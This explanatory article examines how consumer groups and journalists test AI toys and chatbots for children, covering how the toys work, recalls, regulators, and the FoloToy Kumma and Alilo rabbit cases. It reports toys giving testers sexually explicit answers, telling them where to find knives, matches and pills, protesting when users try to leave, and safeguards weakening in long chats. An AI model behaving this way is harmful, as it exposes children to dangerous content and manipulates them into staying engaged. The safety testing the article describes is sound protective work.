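# Civil Society Testing as a Way to Enforce the Safety of Consumer AI Products

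## Consumer AI products, product recalls and the groups that test them

In civil society testing, nonprofit groups and journalists test products and publish what they find, but have no legal power over the companies that sell the products. The practice dates back to the 1930s in the United States and has long covered toys. In the 2020s the testers took up consumer AI products, which are toys, devices, apps and chatbots that are offered to the public and whose behaviour comes from an AI model. After a bad result, some vendors (the companies that sell the finished products under their own names) have halted sales or changed their software without an order from a regulator. How much such pressure can achieve depends partly on how the products work, because the vendor often controls only some of what a product says.

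AI toys add a new technology to a type of product that already had its own safety system. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, uses the term for stuffed animals, robots, dolls and voice-activated devices that connect to the internet to simulate conversation with children. In November 2026, a coalition of child safety groups counted more than 50 of them on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

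### How an AI toy answers a question

*Using Your Own API*, a developer guide from FoloToy, the company that makes the Kumma teddy bear, describes the toy as a client that streams sound over the internet to a server and plays whatever audio comes back. If a child asks the bear where the matches are, other computers process the question and produce the answer.

The microphone is part of the vendor's hardware, and vendors set it up in different ways. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, compared several AI toys. One toy recorded only while someone held down a button. Another started recording when it heard a spoken phrase and continued for ten seconds after the person stopped talking. A third listened all the time, which the researchers discovered when it joined a nearby conversation.

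Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. FoloToy's system uses OpenAI's Whisper by default, according to FoloToy's *Environment Variables*, but it also works with alternatives from Microsoft and Alibaba. Mistakes at this step carry through to the answer. The Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot made this mistake and described a dance move from the game.

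Before the child's words reach a language model, the server adds the vendor's written instructions. FoloToy's *Change System Prompt* lists these in order as a system prompt with general rules, a description of the character and the toy's opening line. The default system prompt begins by stating that the model is ChatGPT and that the user is talking by phone. It includes instructions to use short sentences, avoid lists, ask relevant follow-up questions and not try to end the chat. It does not rule out any subject or mention children, who appear only in the sample character description, which is of a kind, lively friend whose answers a five-year-old can follow. A toy on sale may run on different text from the samples in a developer guide, and anyone who runs the server can rewrite both prompts by editing a file.

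Other designers put safety rules nearer the start of the prompt. ToyTalk, the research system in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), lets children write the toy's character, and its software places a safety directive before the child's text. This makes safe output more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a model's output can depart from its instructions wherever they appear.

The whole package now goes to the language model, a program that has learned the patterns of human language from enormous amounts of text and composes a reply. Toy makers commonly rent one from a model supplier. In 2025 Kumma came with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default, and owners could switch to another company's model on a web page, so two identical bears might give quite different answers. Each request also carries settings. FoloToy limits replies to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default and sets the "temperature",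 which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.7. Partly because of this randomness, the same question can get a different answer the next time, and Murray and colleagues present their recorded replies only as a sample.

The supplier shapes the model's behaviour through training before any vendor adds instructions, and it also decides who may pay to use the model. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets toy companies build on its models under usage policies that require them to "keep minors safe".

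Filters may check the text along the way, but it is rather unclear which company does the filtering. *Moxie Robot* (2023), a privacy review by the Mozilla Foundation, describes how Embodied's learning robot Moxie handled a child's speech. Google transcribed it, and Embodied's own software tried to answer. If that software had no answer, OpenAI received part of the transcript, and Embodied filtered OpenAI's reply before the robot spoke it. In a customer story for Google Cloud, Miko's chief executive calls Google's Gemini model "key" to keeping the company's robots safe. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable kinds, to help prevent harm to minors. FoloToy's guide names three main components of its server, none of which is a filter.

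Last, text-to-speech software turns the reply into a voice. OpenAI is again the default provider for this step, and for the language model, according to FoloToy's *Role Configuration*. A FoloToy toy on standard settings therefore depends on OpenAI to transcribe speech, generate replies and voice them, while FoloToy supplies the body, the server software and the instructions.

Buyers can rarely tell which AI model a toy uses. Murray and colleagues could not establish which model the Miko 3 used, because neither the packaging nor the product page named it. Curio's published information also leaves unclear whose model its stuffed rocket, Grok, uses. Murray and colleagues found OpenAI and Perplexity AI only in the fine print, in a list of companies that might receive a child's data. Curio writes that its toys run on a language model "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude" and also that its model is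 built specifically for its toys. In another article, Curio names its outside vendors as Kids Web Services and Azure Cognitive Services.

Earlier talking dolls, such as Mattel's Hello Barbie from 2015, were simpler. Hello Barbie also needed the internet. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to the company's servers. But the software there compared the child's words with thousands of lines that writers had composed in advance, and the doll played the most relevant one. It could bring up details from a conversation weeks earlier. Mattel eventually withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

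A person with access to that database could have read every line before the doll went on sale, and Mattel could have deleted a bad one. When a toy composes a new reply each time, testers can only sample its answers. To prevent a bad answer, the vendor has to change the instructions, the filter or the model and hope that the change also covers questions nobody has asked yet.

Chatbots and companion apps (chatbots that play a friend or partner) work in much the same way, but without a plush toy. Sometimes one company is both the vendor and the model supplier, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT.

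### Stop-sales, recalls and remote fixes

Some kinds of product withdrawal do nothing for families that already own the product. A stop-sale, such as FoloToy's suspension of its AI toys in 2025, only halts new sales. Delisting, in which a retailer removes the product from its shelves or website, has the same limit. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s. They had to ask separately for warnings and refunds for families who had already bought one.

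In a recall, the vendor tells owners of units already sold about a hazard and offers a remedy such as a refund, repair or replacement. A recall is voluntary if the vendor agrees to it, in the US usually after negotiating with the safety regulator, and mandatory if a regulator or court orders it. Murray and colleagues write that virtually all US recalls are voluntary. In October 2025, for example, In Motion Design recalled about 98,350 Evermore Surprise Eggs because the toy airplane inside contained more lead than federal law allows. The correction rate is the share of recalled units that are returned, repaired, replaced or destroyed.

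A toy containing lead stays hazardous until someone takes it away, but a vendor can fix software remotely by changing the instructions, filters or model on its own servers, so the owner has nothing to send back. Curio's *What is an AI Toy?* advertises regular Wi-Fi updates as a way to improve a toy after purchase. Updates could also make a toy worse, and the owner might not notice either change. A promised fix therefore calls for a later retest of the same product. Remote fixes also require the vendor to still be in business. Curio warns parents about Anki, a robot maker that went bankrupt and left its customers' toys without support.

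### The agencies

Congress created the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 to deal with dangerous toys and household goods. The CPSC enforces standards, such as the limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, and checks imports with customs officers. It also negotiates recalls, but has no automatic authority to order them. In the first half of 2025 it issued 498 notices of violation for toys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with unfair and deceptive business practices and with children's privacy online. In 2025 it added voiceprints to the identifiers covered by its children's privacy rules, which matters for toys that recognise a child's voice, as Curio explains to its customers. That September the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. In March 2026 two senators asked the FTC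 to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were marketing AI toys deceptively (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

In the European Union, national authorities enforce product safety rules in their own markets and share alerts through a system called Safety Gate. When an authority acts against a dangerous non-food product, it files an alert so that authorities in other countries can look for the same product in their own shops. The European Commission publishes the alerts. Safety Gate does not test products or order recalls.

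### Who does the testing

Consumer Reports began in 1936 as Consumers Union, 36 years before the CPSC. It is the model of the membership laboratory, an organisation that buys products in shops as any customer would, tests them itself and publishes ratings for the members who fund the work. It also monitors the CPSC. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that former CPSC staff fear more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever. Which? has done similar work in Britain since 1957. Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which dates from 1964, also publishes comparative tests, but the federal government set it up as a foundation, and it has readers instead of members.

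Campaign groups test products to change what companies and lawmakers do. US PIRG, a network of public interest research groups, published its first annual *Trouble in Toyland* report in 1986, and for most of its history the report covered hazards like choking and lead. The fortieth edition, in November 2025, covered AI toys alongside toxic chemicals, magnets and button batteries. The researchers bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth, a $97 robot, could not stay connected to the internet. They looked at inappropriate content, features that encourage long use, privacy and parental controls. The 2026 edition covered seven chatbot toys.

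Not every toy safety group has followed PIRG in covering AI. World Against Toys Causing Harm (W.A.T.C.H.) publishes a list of the ten worst toys each year before the holidays, and WFTV's *W.A.T.C.H. announces worst toy list for 2026* (2026) shows that every toy on the 2026 list is there for a physical danger such as choking, suffocation or eye injury. The Norwegian Consumer Council is harder to classify because the Norwegian state funds it, although it campaigns independently and has no power to order a product off the market. It was testing internet-connected dolls as early as 2016.

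Child-media raters have traditionally told parents whether a film or game suits a child of a given age. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) applies this approach to AI toys as a category and rates their overall risk "Unacceptable". In its tests, 27% of the toys' outputs were inappropriate for children, including mentions of self-harm, drugs and risky behaviour. Common Sense Media concluded that the toys are not safe for children aged 5 and under.

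Newsrooms test products too, often informally. In August 2025 a New York Times reporter described how a friend got one of Curio's toys to say where in a house to find bleach, knives, matches and guns. Murray and colleagues cite the episode but caution that it took more aggressive prompting than their own tests, and that a young child might never manage it. Journalists can also get a vendor to respond to another group's test. After PIRG criticised a talking rabbit from the company Alilo in 2025, NBC News obtained a statement from Alilo that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review", Daily Voice reports.

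## When a product test works as enforcement

PIRG cannot fine a toy maker or take a teddy bear off the market. Its findings have force only if somebody else acts on them, and a good deal can go wrong between a researcher's first question to a toy and a working repair. A test works as enforcement if five conditions hold:

1. Someone finds a fault, judged by a standard that other people accept.
2. They trace it to a company with the power to fix it.
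3. The fault costs that company more than a fix would.
4. The company remedies the fault, ideally for existing owners as well as new buyers.
5. Someone other than the company checks that the remedy works.

The standard for lead in toys is simple because federal law sets a numerical limit and a laboratory can measure the lead. No such number exists for a teddy bear's conversation, so PIRG has to set its own standard. In December 2025 it wrote that AI toys "shouldn't be capable of having sexually explicit conversations, period", as Harding reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). A vendor can dispute that standard, but will find it harder to do so if it has already accepted a similar one in a contract. When Murray and colleagues asked OpenAI about toys, the company referred them to its usage policies, which forbid developers to expose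 minors to "graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content".

### Other ways to put pressure on a vendor

In principle, a regulator can meet all five conditions by itself. The law sets both the standard and the penalty, and inspectors can return to check. Murray and colleagues report that the CPSC recommended seizure for nearly two-thirds of the toy shipments that received violation notices in the first half of 2025. Civil society testers have to rely on others, such as shoppers, a retailer or the vendor's supplier, to impose the penalty.

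Certification normally comes before any complaint. A company asks for an inspection and can display a seal if it passes. The main penalty for failing is losing the seal. The certifier checks only what its standard covers. Miko, for example, describes its robot as "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified". COPPA is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, so complying with it is no evidence of how the robot will answer a question about matches.

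A lawsuit can cost a company far more than a bad test result, and a court can order a remedy. But a lawsuit usually starts after someone has been harmed. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI for wrongful death after the 16-year-old, who had consulted ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025. Testers can act earlier because they ask the product dangerous questions themselves.

A boycott tries to reduce a company's sales directly, and its organisers may or may not have test results to support it. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that Fairplay, a US group that campaigns on children's behalf as consumers, was among the organisations that warned families against AI toys in November 2025. A year later Rachel Franz, a program director at Fairplay, complained that "more and more keep showing up" on Amazon, eBay and other marketplaces, according to Daily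 Voice. The warning didn't stop vendors from entering the market, though even more toys might have appeared without it.

Customer reviews cover many more products than PIRG could, but most reviewers describe one unit after normal use and have no plan for provoking a failure. A parent whose child never asks the toy about knives might honestly give it five stars. Sellers can also fake reviews, so Murray and colleagues tell shoppers to look for genuine ones. Few customers check months later whether the company fixed what they complained about.

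### Private politics and the watchdog's place

Testers apply a kind of pressure that David Baron, a political economist at Stanford University, called "private politics" in his 2003 article of that title. The term covers conflicts that a company and its critics settle without relying on lawmakers or courts. In a typical campaign, activists make a demand and threaten to harm the company if it refuses, for example through a boycott or bad publicity. They may also offer a reward, such as public praise. A company that cares only about money gives in when refusing would cost it more than agreeing.

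PIRG's toy reports contain all of these elements, including the reward. In 2026 its researchers noted that the Miko 3 protested less often than before when they ended a conversation, and that its chatbot could be switched off completely. Miko soon told *Newsweek* that PIRG had found it to have the "most consistent safety guardrails" (Giella, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, 2026). Amazon still removed Miko that season, according to Fairplay's list of removed brands, which also includes vendors whose toys had done much worse. If retailers punish better and worse products alike, vendors have less reason to pay for improvements.

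Baron's comparison of costs also helps explain why somebody has to check the remedy. Suppose a vendor could fix its toy for $50,000 and would lose $200,000 in sales if testers caught the same fault again (both figures are invented). It could save the $50,000 by promising a review and changing nothing. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will retest the toy and find the fault, its expected loss from the empty promise is $20,000, less than the cost of the fix. At 50%, the expected loss is $100,000, so fixing the toy is cheaper. The break-even point is 25%, the cost of the fix divided by the cost of a second exposure. Testers can therefore change a vendor's behaviour by making a retest more likely, even if their reports get no more attention than before.

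Private politics explains when companies yield to critics, not whether the critics are right that a product is dangerous. A company may give in to a false accusation because fighting it would be expensive, and it may ignore a true one that hardly affects sales.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should usually try persuasion first, then move up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if the company doesn't respond. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. Persuasion works partly because the company knows tougher penalties can follow.

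An agency that bargains with the same companies for years may start to serve their interests. Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a public interest group that watches both the agency and the company. The group would get all the information the agency has, a seat at the negotiations and the same right to sue the company. Other groups should be able to compete for the position, in case the group that holds it also becomes too friendly with the people it watches.

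PIRG has only a small part of what they proposed. The CPSC publishes its violation notices, so PIRG can see which shipments of ordinary toys the agency has stopped. To check an AI toy, PIRG has to buy it and talk to it. Harding reports that in December 2025 PIRG was still urging companies to let outside researchers test their products before release. Most of the pyramid's upper steps are also missing, because US toy law limits lead but has no similar limit for conversations about sex. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, calls this a "regulatory vacuum". In their theory, the watchdog makes a regulator do its job, but the groups that test AI toys have had to look for a company that can do that job instead.

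### Kumma, November 2025 to November 2026

For FoloToy's Kumma bear, that company was OpenAI. PIRG's embargo ended at 3 a.m. on Thursday 13 November 2025. Its researchers had found that the $99 bear would discuss sex at length, bring up sexual ideas they hadn't mentioned, and tell them where to find knives and matches. In a clip PIRG later showed, Kumma said that "matches are for grown-ups to use carefully" and then explained how to light one.

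The fault was easy to trace because FoloToy sold the bear through its own website with an OpenAI model as the default. Either company could change what the bear said. OpenAI had also just told PIRG its rules for developers, so ignoring a customer that was breaking them would have been awkward.

On Friday 14 November, a day after the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to Harding. OPB, publishing on Thursday 20 November, put OpenAI's statement about the suspension earlier that week. Both may be right if OpenAI acted on the Friday and confirmed it to reporters after the weekend. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, so it is unclear whether bears already sold stopped talking.

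FoloToy also stopped selling its AI toys for a time. The suspension was probably not the only reason, since the company was getting a lot of bad press in the same few days. But bad press would only have made the bear harder to sell, whereas without a language model FoloToy would have had little to sell except a stuffed animal with a speaker in it.

Kumma was back on sale about a week after the suspension. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or what "kink" means. PIRG published these results in December, four weeks after the first report (Park (2026) cites the publication in a footnote). Faye Park, PIRG's president, gives the date as 11 December in an email to supporters, while Harding, writing on 12 December, describes the publication as that day's news.

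The evidence does not settle whether the bear came back with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or a different model. Murray and colleagues had found GPT-4o in November. Harding describes Kumma as running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, but the description accompanies the clip in which Kumma still defines "kink" and gives instructions for lighting a match, so it most likely refers to the bear before the repair. It could also be a mistake, because GPT-4o mini is the model that Alilo advertised for its rabbit, which appears in the same article.

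The gap matters because the better result has at least two possible explanations. FoloToy may have written stricter instructions or added a filter, in which case it learned something it could apply to its other toys. Or it may have switched to a model that was already more cautious, and another switch could undo the improvement. If owners can still choose a different model, PIRG's good result applies only to the settings its researchers used.

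The December retest was also fairly easy to prepare for. PIRG had published its complaints about matches and sexual topics, so a vendor in a hurry could block only those subjects. The November 2026 test is better evidence. Daily Voice reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, where the safety filters of two other toys became less reliable. A repair that holds for a year is probably more than a list of forbidden words. Still, PIRG found the fault, publicised it and then judged the repair, so all the public evidence that Kumma improved comes from one organisation.

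### Alilo's rabbit, December 2025 to November 2026

Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, China, makes what it calls "edutainment products" for children up to age 6. PIRG's December 2025 publication included a video of Alilo's Smart AI Bunny explaining what "kink" means. The rabbit did not list particular kinks but, as Harding describes it, seemed to encourage the listener to explore the subject. PIRG conceded that a young child might not use the word but pointed out that children pick up such terms from older siblings or at school.

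PIRG easily identified the vendor, Alilo, but the model's supplier remained unconfirmed. Alilo advertised the rabbit as using GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no activity from Alilo's domain on its API, the channel through which developers send requests to its models. It said it was investigating. Alilo may have reached the model through an intermediary, or the advertisement may have been wrong. Either way, OpenAI had no obvious account to suspend, whereas it did have one in FoloToy's case.

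That left publicity as the main penalty, and it doesn't seem to have been enough. Alilo did not answer Harding's request for comment before publication. The review it promised through NBC News was not a remedy, since Alilo could announce a review without changing the toy.

PIRG retested the rabbit for its 2026 report, which came out by 17 November. The toy again gave sexually explicit answers, this time including advice on "safe words" and restraints. It also told researchers where to look for bleach, knives, batteries and plastic bags. "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient," PIRG wrote, as Daily Voice reports. That wording leaves open whether Alilo had made any fix. About eleven months had passed since the first test, including one Christmas season and most of the run-up to the next. Alilo marketed the rabbit for children as young as 3 and charged $4.99 a month for its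 chatbot.

The second failure did have a consequence for Alilo. By 20 November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the products that PIRG flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). Alilo's rabbit was among those products, according to *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026). The delisting came too late, however, to show whether Alilo would respond with a real repair.

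OpenAI's suspension probably explains the difference between the two toys, though two toys are too few to prove it. Other differences may also have contributed. Kumma's first result was worse than the rabbit's and got more attention. FoloToy sold the bear itself, so it could halt sales in an afternoon, while Alilo's rabbit was on several retailers' websites. General progress in AI models is a weaker explanation, since any vendor could have benefited from it and the rabbit still failed a year later.

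### PIRG's 150 recalls and other actions

PIRG claims that its toy reports led to at least 150 recalls and other actions in about 30 years, or roughly five a year. Most of those cases involved ordinary hazards such as choking and toxic chemicals, and came long before toys had chatbots in them.

The total depends heavily on what counts as an action. LaRose Industries took one action when it recalled about 224,100 Cra-Z-Art jewellery kits in March 2025 because of a prohibited chemical in the resin, but a shop that deletes one web page has also taken one. Kumma could add one to the total, or three if PIRG counted OpenAI's suspension, FoloToy's stop-sale and the repair separately. In a simple count, helping to pass a law would also be one action, even though a ban like the one Congress passed in 2008 on three phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) in children's toys affects far more toys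 than any single recall.

At least three organizations claimed credit for themselves or their allies within two days of Amazon's removal of AI toys in late 2026. WSB-TV's *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026) links the removal in its headline to the Atlanta station's own tests. Fairplay credited parents and activists, after its coalition's letter of 23 November. PIRG announced that Amazon had removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified, as Tangermann reported in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026). If each organization kept a tally like PIRG's, the same Amazon decision could appear in every tally.

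The coalition sent its letter on 23 November, so the letter can't have caused the removals that Belsky reported on 20 November, though it may well have contributed to the wider removal that followed. Amazon also had legal reasons to act. California had passed a moratorium on certain AI toys that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York's governor signed a similar law on 24 November. Those laws would have forced Amazon to drop many of the toys in two large states within months. They did not require it to drop them across the country before Christmas, so the campaigners and testers have their strongest claim to credit for the timing and national scope of the removal.

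For ordinary toys, it is even harder to know what would have happened anyway, because the CPSC is looking for the same hazards. Inspectors flagged shipments of the Evermore Surprise Eggs at the border, and the recall came a month before the eggs appeared in PIRG's report. Matching recalls to the toys in PIRG's reports would wrongly credit PIRG with that one. Murray and colleagues write that in nearly a quarter of the 498 violation cases from the first half of 2025, some of the toys may already have been on the market and the CPSC recommended a recall. That makes about 120 recommendations in six months, compared with PIRG's five actions a year. The comparison is rough, since companies may not follow every recommendation and 2025 may not resemble the 1990s. But with so much official activity, some of the toys PIRG named would probably have been recalled even without its reports.

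A proper check would need the date the CPSC opened each case and some sign that the agency or the company acted on PIRG's finding. It would also have to account for successes that don't produce a recall, such as a toy maker quietly changing a design in September because it fears PIRG's November report. So 150 could overstate the number of recalls PIRG caused and still understate its influence. Kumma is a more convincing case than an unexplained entry in that total, because no US agency was known to be pursuing the bear, and OpenAI, which already monitored its services for violations, acted only after PIRG published.

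Even a recall that PIRG undoubtedly caused may not meet all five conditions. Its researchers bought recalled toys again in 2025, although selling them is illegal. The injury figures also don't show an obvious benefit from four decades of reports. Americans buy about 3 billion toys and games a year, and emergency rooms treat at least 150,000 toy-related injuries among children aged 14 and under. Murray and colleagues write that most experts believe toys are safer than they used to be, but that they "don't see that in the numbers". Some of those injuries come from misuse, which a recall wouldn't prevent.

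## How toys and chatbots are tested, and how far to trust the results

U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2015) also wrote that its 150 recalls and other actions "amply demonstrated" the validity of its methods. The count leaves out false alarms, so it can't show how often PIRG was wrong. The argument still has some force for physical hazards, because the CPSC and the toy maker can repeat PIRG's measurement before they agree to act, but they can't repeat a conversation with an AI teddy bear in quite the same way.

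### Tests with a pass mark

The small-parts cylinder is one of the simplest tests in toy safety. It is an open tube roughly the size of a small child's throat, 1.25 inches wide, with a sloping floor that makes it between 1 and 2.25 inches deep. A laboratory drops, twists and pulls a toy meant for children under 3, then puts the toy and any pieces that came off into the cylinder without squashing them. If anything fits entirely inside, the toy fails. Two laboratories testing the same toy should nearly always get the same result. Parents can do a rough version at home with a toilet-paper tube, which is slightly wider and therefore stricter.

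Testing for lead takes more equipment but is just as objective. Murray and colleagues explain that the limit is 100 parts per million in the material of a children's product and 90 in its paint or other coating. A 50-gram plastic part can therefore legally contain up to 5 milligrams of lead. In the first half of 2025, the CPSC cited 65 toy shipments for too much lead in the material and 11 for too much in the paint. PIRG uses a CPSC-accredited laboratory for its own chemical tests. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *32nd Annual "Trouble in Toyland" Survey Finds Dangerous Toys on Store Shelves* (2017) described fidget spinners "full of lead", and anyone who doubted this could have had another laboratory test the same spinner.

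A vendor can still dispute which products the limit covers. US law defines children's products as those "designed or intended primarily" for children of 12 or younger, so a higher age on the label may help the vendor claim that the rules don't apply. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes cuddly, colourful AI toys labelled 13+ whose advertising shows children aged 3 to 8.

Some features of AI toys also have a pass mark, because the vendor has promised something specific. Miko advertised screen-time limits for parents who paid for a subscription. Murray and colleagues subscribed, set a limit of 30 minutes a day with a break every 15, and found that the robot enforced neither setting. Its app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when they had used the robot for more than an hour. Daily Voice reports that in the 2026 tests, the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, photographed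 a researcher while in "Minor Mode", which Ropet claims prevents new photos. Anyone with the toy and a clock or a phone can check results like these, and the vendor has little ground to call the standard unfair because it made the promise itself.

Conversation is much harder to grade. When PIRG's researchers asked whether God was real, the Miko 3 said a human could give a better answer, while Kumma said many people believe in God or in different gods. Murray and colleagues thought many parents would accept such answers, but many others would rather discuss the question with their children themselves. The toys' advertised ages ranged from 3 to 12, and a reply that suits a 12-year-old may be wrong for a 3-year-old.

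Even a refusal can be hard to classify. During a BBC investigation in November 2026, an AI teddy bear answered a question about how babies are made with "I can't help with killing you", apparently because it had misheard. TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* describes the bear as talking about suicide. A grader could also record the reply as a correct refusal of a request that nobody had made, though it would worry the parent of a three-year-old under either label.

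Retailers may end up setting a safety standard that AI toys must meet. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* that Amazon removed AI toys made by brands it had not approved, and that sellers must now meet new safety and privacy rules. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that it was still unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future. If Amazon published its criteria, outside testers could measure every toy against the same rules instead of each continuing to use their own.

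### What the testers did

PIRG's 2025 test was more like a long interview than a laboratory measurement. The researchers set the user's age to 5 on Curio's Grok and the Miko 3 (Kumma had no age setting). They asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and brought up sex, illegal drugs and violence. They raised these topics early in a conversation and again in chats lasting 10 minutes to an hour. To test whether the toys would discourage a child from leaving, they said things like "I have to go now" and "I want to play with my friends". The Miko 3 sometimes responded to the second statement by playing a nursery rhyme with a music video.

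Chat length made a big difference. Early on, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence or send the user to an adult, although Kumma often gave some information first. Kumma became sexually explicit in longer conversations, so a five-minute test of each toy might have missed its worst fault. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, and PIRG had seen something similar in chatbot "therapists" on the platform Character.AI.

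But an hour of conversation doesn't test every toy equally well. The Miko 3 usually lost each prompt before the next one. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't answer. A toy with so little memory can't drift very far from where a conversation began, which probably makes it safer as well as duller. But its good result is weak evidence of how well its filters would work if Miko gave it a better memory.

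The toys differed in which dangerous objects they gave locations for. Grok, Curio's rocket, said only where to look for plastic bags. The Miko 3 gave locations for bags and matches, and Kumma for bags, matches, knives and pills. A year later TechRadar quoted PIRG's summary that all three toys "told us where to find potentially dangerous objects in the house", with bags, matches and knives as the examples. The list is accurate for the three toys together, but many readers will have concluded that Grok tells children where to find knives.

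In 2026 PIRG tested seven toys. The $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave researchers "a detailed 10-point list" of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The panda and Alilo's rabbit both gave sexually explicit answers. PIRG also retested Kumma and the Miko 3, and found that Curio's rocket and the Ropet pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that the Ebloma yeti, probably the seventh toy, explained where to find batteries and plastic bags.

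Two of the seven toys PIRG tested were sexually explicit, but PIRG didn't choose the seven at random, so we can't infer that 29% of AI toys on the market have the same problem. The market is also large, with more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone, according to Murray and colleagues. Testing well-known toys is a sensible way to protect the most children with a small budget, but it leaves obscure toys, which may well be worse, almost unexamined.

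Common Sense Media tested three toys that were popular at the time: Curio's plush toy Grem, the stuffed dinosaur Bondu, and the Miko 3. Its researchers talked to them aloud, partly with prepared questions and partly in free play, using accounts with ages set from 6 to 13. They recorded and transcribed their sessions with the Miko 3 because, unlike Grem and Bondu, it doesn't supply written transcripts. The finding that 27% of outputs were inappropriate depends on Common Sense Media's own rubric for what suits a child's age.

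The group's best-known recommendation is that children aged 5 and under should not use AI toys at all, but none of the test accounts had an age below 6. The recommendation depends mainly on the argument that young children can't reliably tell an AI from a real person and may form attachments to a toy that only seems to care about them. That argument may be right, but its strength doesn't depend on the 27% figure.

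NBC News tested five toys in December 2025, including the Miko 3, Grok, Alilo's rabbit and a plush toy called Miiloo. Its reporters asked about some of the same dangers as PIRG, and Miiloo explained how to light a match and sharpen a knife. They also asked about Chinese politics, and Miiloo insisted that Taiwan was part of China. PIRG had listed politics among its sensitive topics, but its 2025 report includes no toy's answer to a political question. A toy can do well in one group's report because the report doesn't cover its weakness.

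The Miko 3 has been through all of these tests and received very different verdicts. PIRG thought it had some of the better guardrails in 2025, while Common Sense Media rated the overall risk of its product category "Unacceptable". The two groups may have seen much the same behaviour, since Common Sense Media also marks toys down for encouraging emotional attachment, collecting data and working unreliably. Miko told Giella that its robot beats leading general-purpose AI models on the company's internal child-safety benchmarks. That is a rather low standard, because those models were built mainly for adults. Outsiders would also need the questions and the scoring to check the claim.

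### Why 27% is not the rate in ordinary play

Common Sense Media's 27% figure depends on what its researchers chose to say, and they deliberately included some sensitive topics. If a toy answers half of all sensitive questions inappropriately and everything else well, a tester who asks 100 questions, 54 of them sensitive, will get 27 inappropriate answers. If only one in 100 of a child's questions is sensitive, the same toy will answer about 0.5% of the child's questions inappropriately. Apart from the 27%, these figures are invented for illustration.

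The 27% also combines faults that differ greatly in seriousness, from content about self-harm to inappropriate boundaries. A parent would want to know how much of the total came from each kind.

In a national poll that Common Sense Media published the same month, only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys said that the toy had said something inappropriate. The group compares this with its own figure of 27% and concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. It is probably right that parents miss a lot. A third of these parents were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate, as one would expect when a child plays alone with a toy that may not provide a transcript.

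But the 27% is a share of replies, while the 4% is a share of parents, who were looking back over all the time their child had spent with the toy. If 27% of replies in ordinary play were inappropriate, and each reply were independent of the others, about 96% of children would hear something inappropriate within their first ten replies (1 − 0.73^10). For only 4% of parents to report it, nearly all the others would have to miss or forgive remarks made every few minutes.

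More likely, the rate in ordinary play is far below 27% and parents also overlook some of what happens. Some parents may be less strict than Common Sense Media's raters. A parent whose ten-year-old asks what cocaine is, for example, might be happy with a toy that answers that it is a harmful drug. Neither number is a good estimate of how often a child hears something harmful, and it would be a mistake to average them.

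### How many clean conversations are enough

Rare bad answers are hard to find by talking to a toy. If a toy gives at least one bad answer in a fraction p of its sessions, and one session doesn't affect the next, the chance that n sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with the usual 95% confidence, testers need enough clean sessions to bring that chance down to 5%. When p is small, they need about 3/p, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

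Thirty sessions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and running that many on each toy would be a lot of work for a small nonprofit that tests several.

| Sessions with a bad answer | Chance that 30 sessions are all clean | Clean sessions needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
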